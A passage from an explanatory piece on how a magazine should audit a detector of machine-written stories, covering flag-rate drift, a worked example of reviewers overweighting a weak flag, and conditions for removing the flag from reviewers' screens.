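The share of submissions that the detector flags also provides a warning without extra work. With rates of 26% and 9%, the share should stay between those two figures whatever the base rate, apart from chance variation. If it goes well outside that range, at least one of the rates has changed. A rise within the range, say from 10% to 15%, could mean more machine-written stories or more false alarms, and only a new test can show which.

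A detector whose error rates haven't changed can still do more harm than good if reviewers overrate it. Suppose both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Before seeing the flag, a reviewer has 100 stories with a 15% chance that accepting them is a mistake, and 20 with a 40% chance. Accepting them all would produce 23 mistakes on average. If she gives the flag its measured weight, she rejects only the flagged stories from the 40% group and makes 22 mistakes. If she treats the flag's ratio as 9.3, she rejects flagged stories from both groups and makes nearly 26. The magazine should show her the audit and let her try again. If she still overrates the flag that much, or if reviewers judge stories with known answers just as well when the software hides the result, the magazine should remove the flag from the screen.

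It should also remove the flag if the false alarms fall mainly on one group of authors and no change of cutoff fixes this, or if the interval for the likelihood ratio includes 1. The same applies if reviewers no longer have time to read a story before looking at the flag, because a flag this weak can't justify rejecting an unread story.
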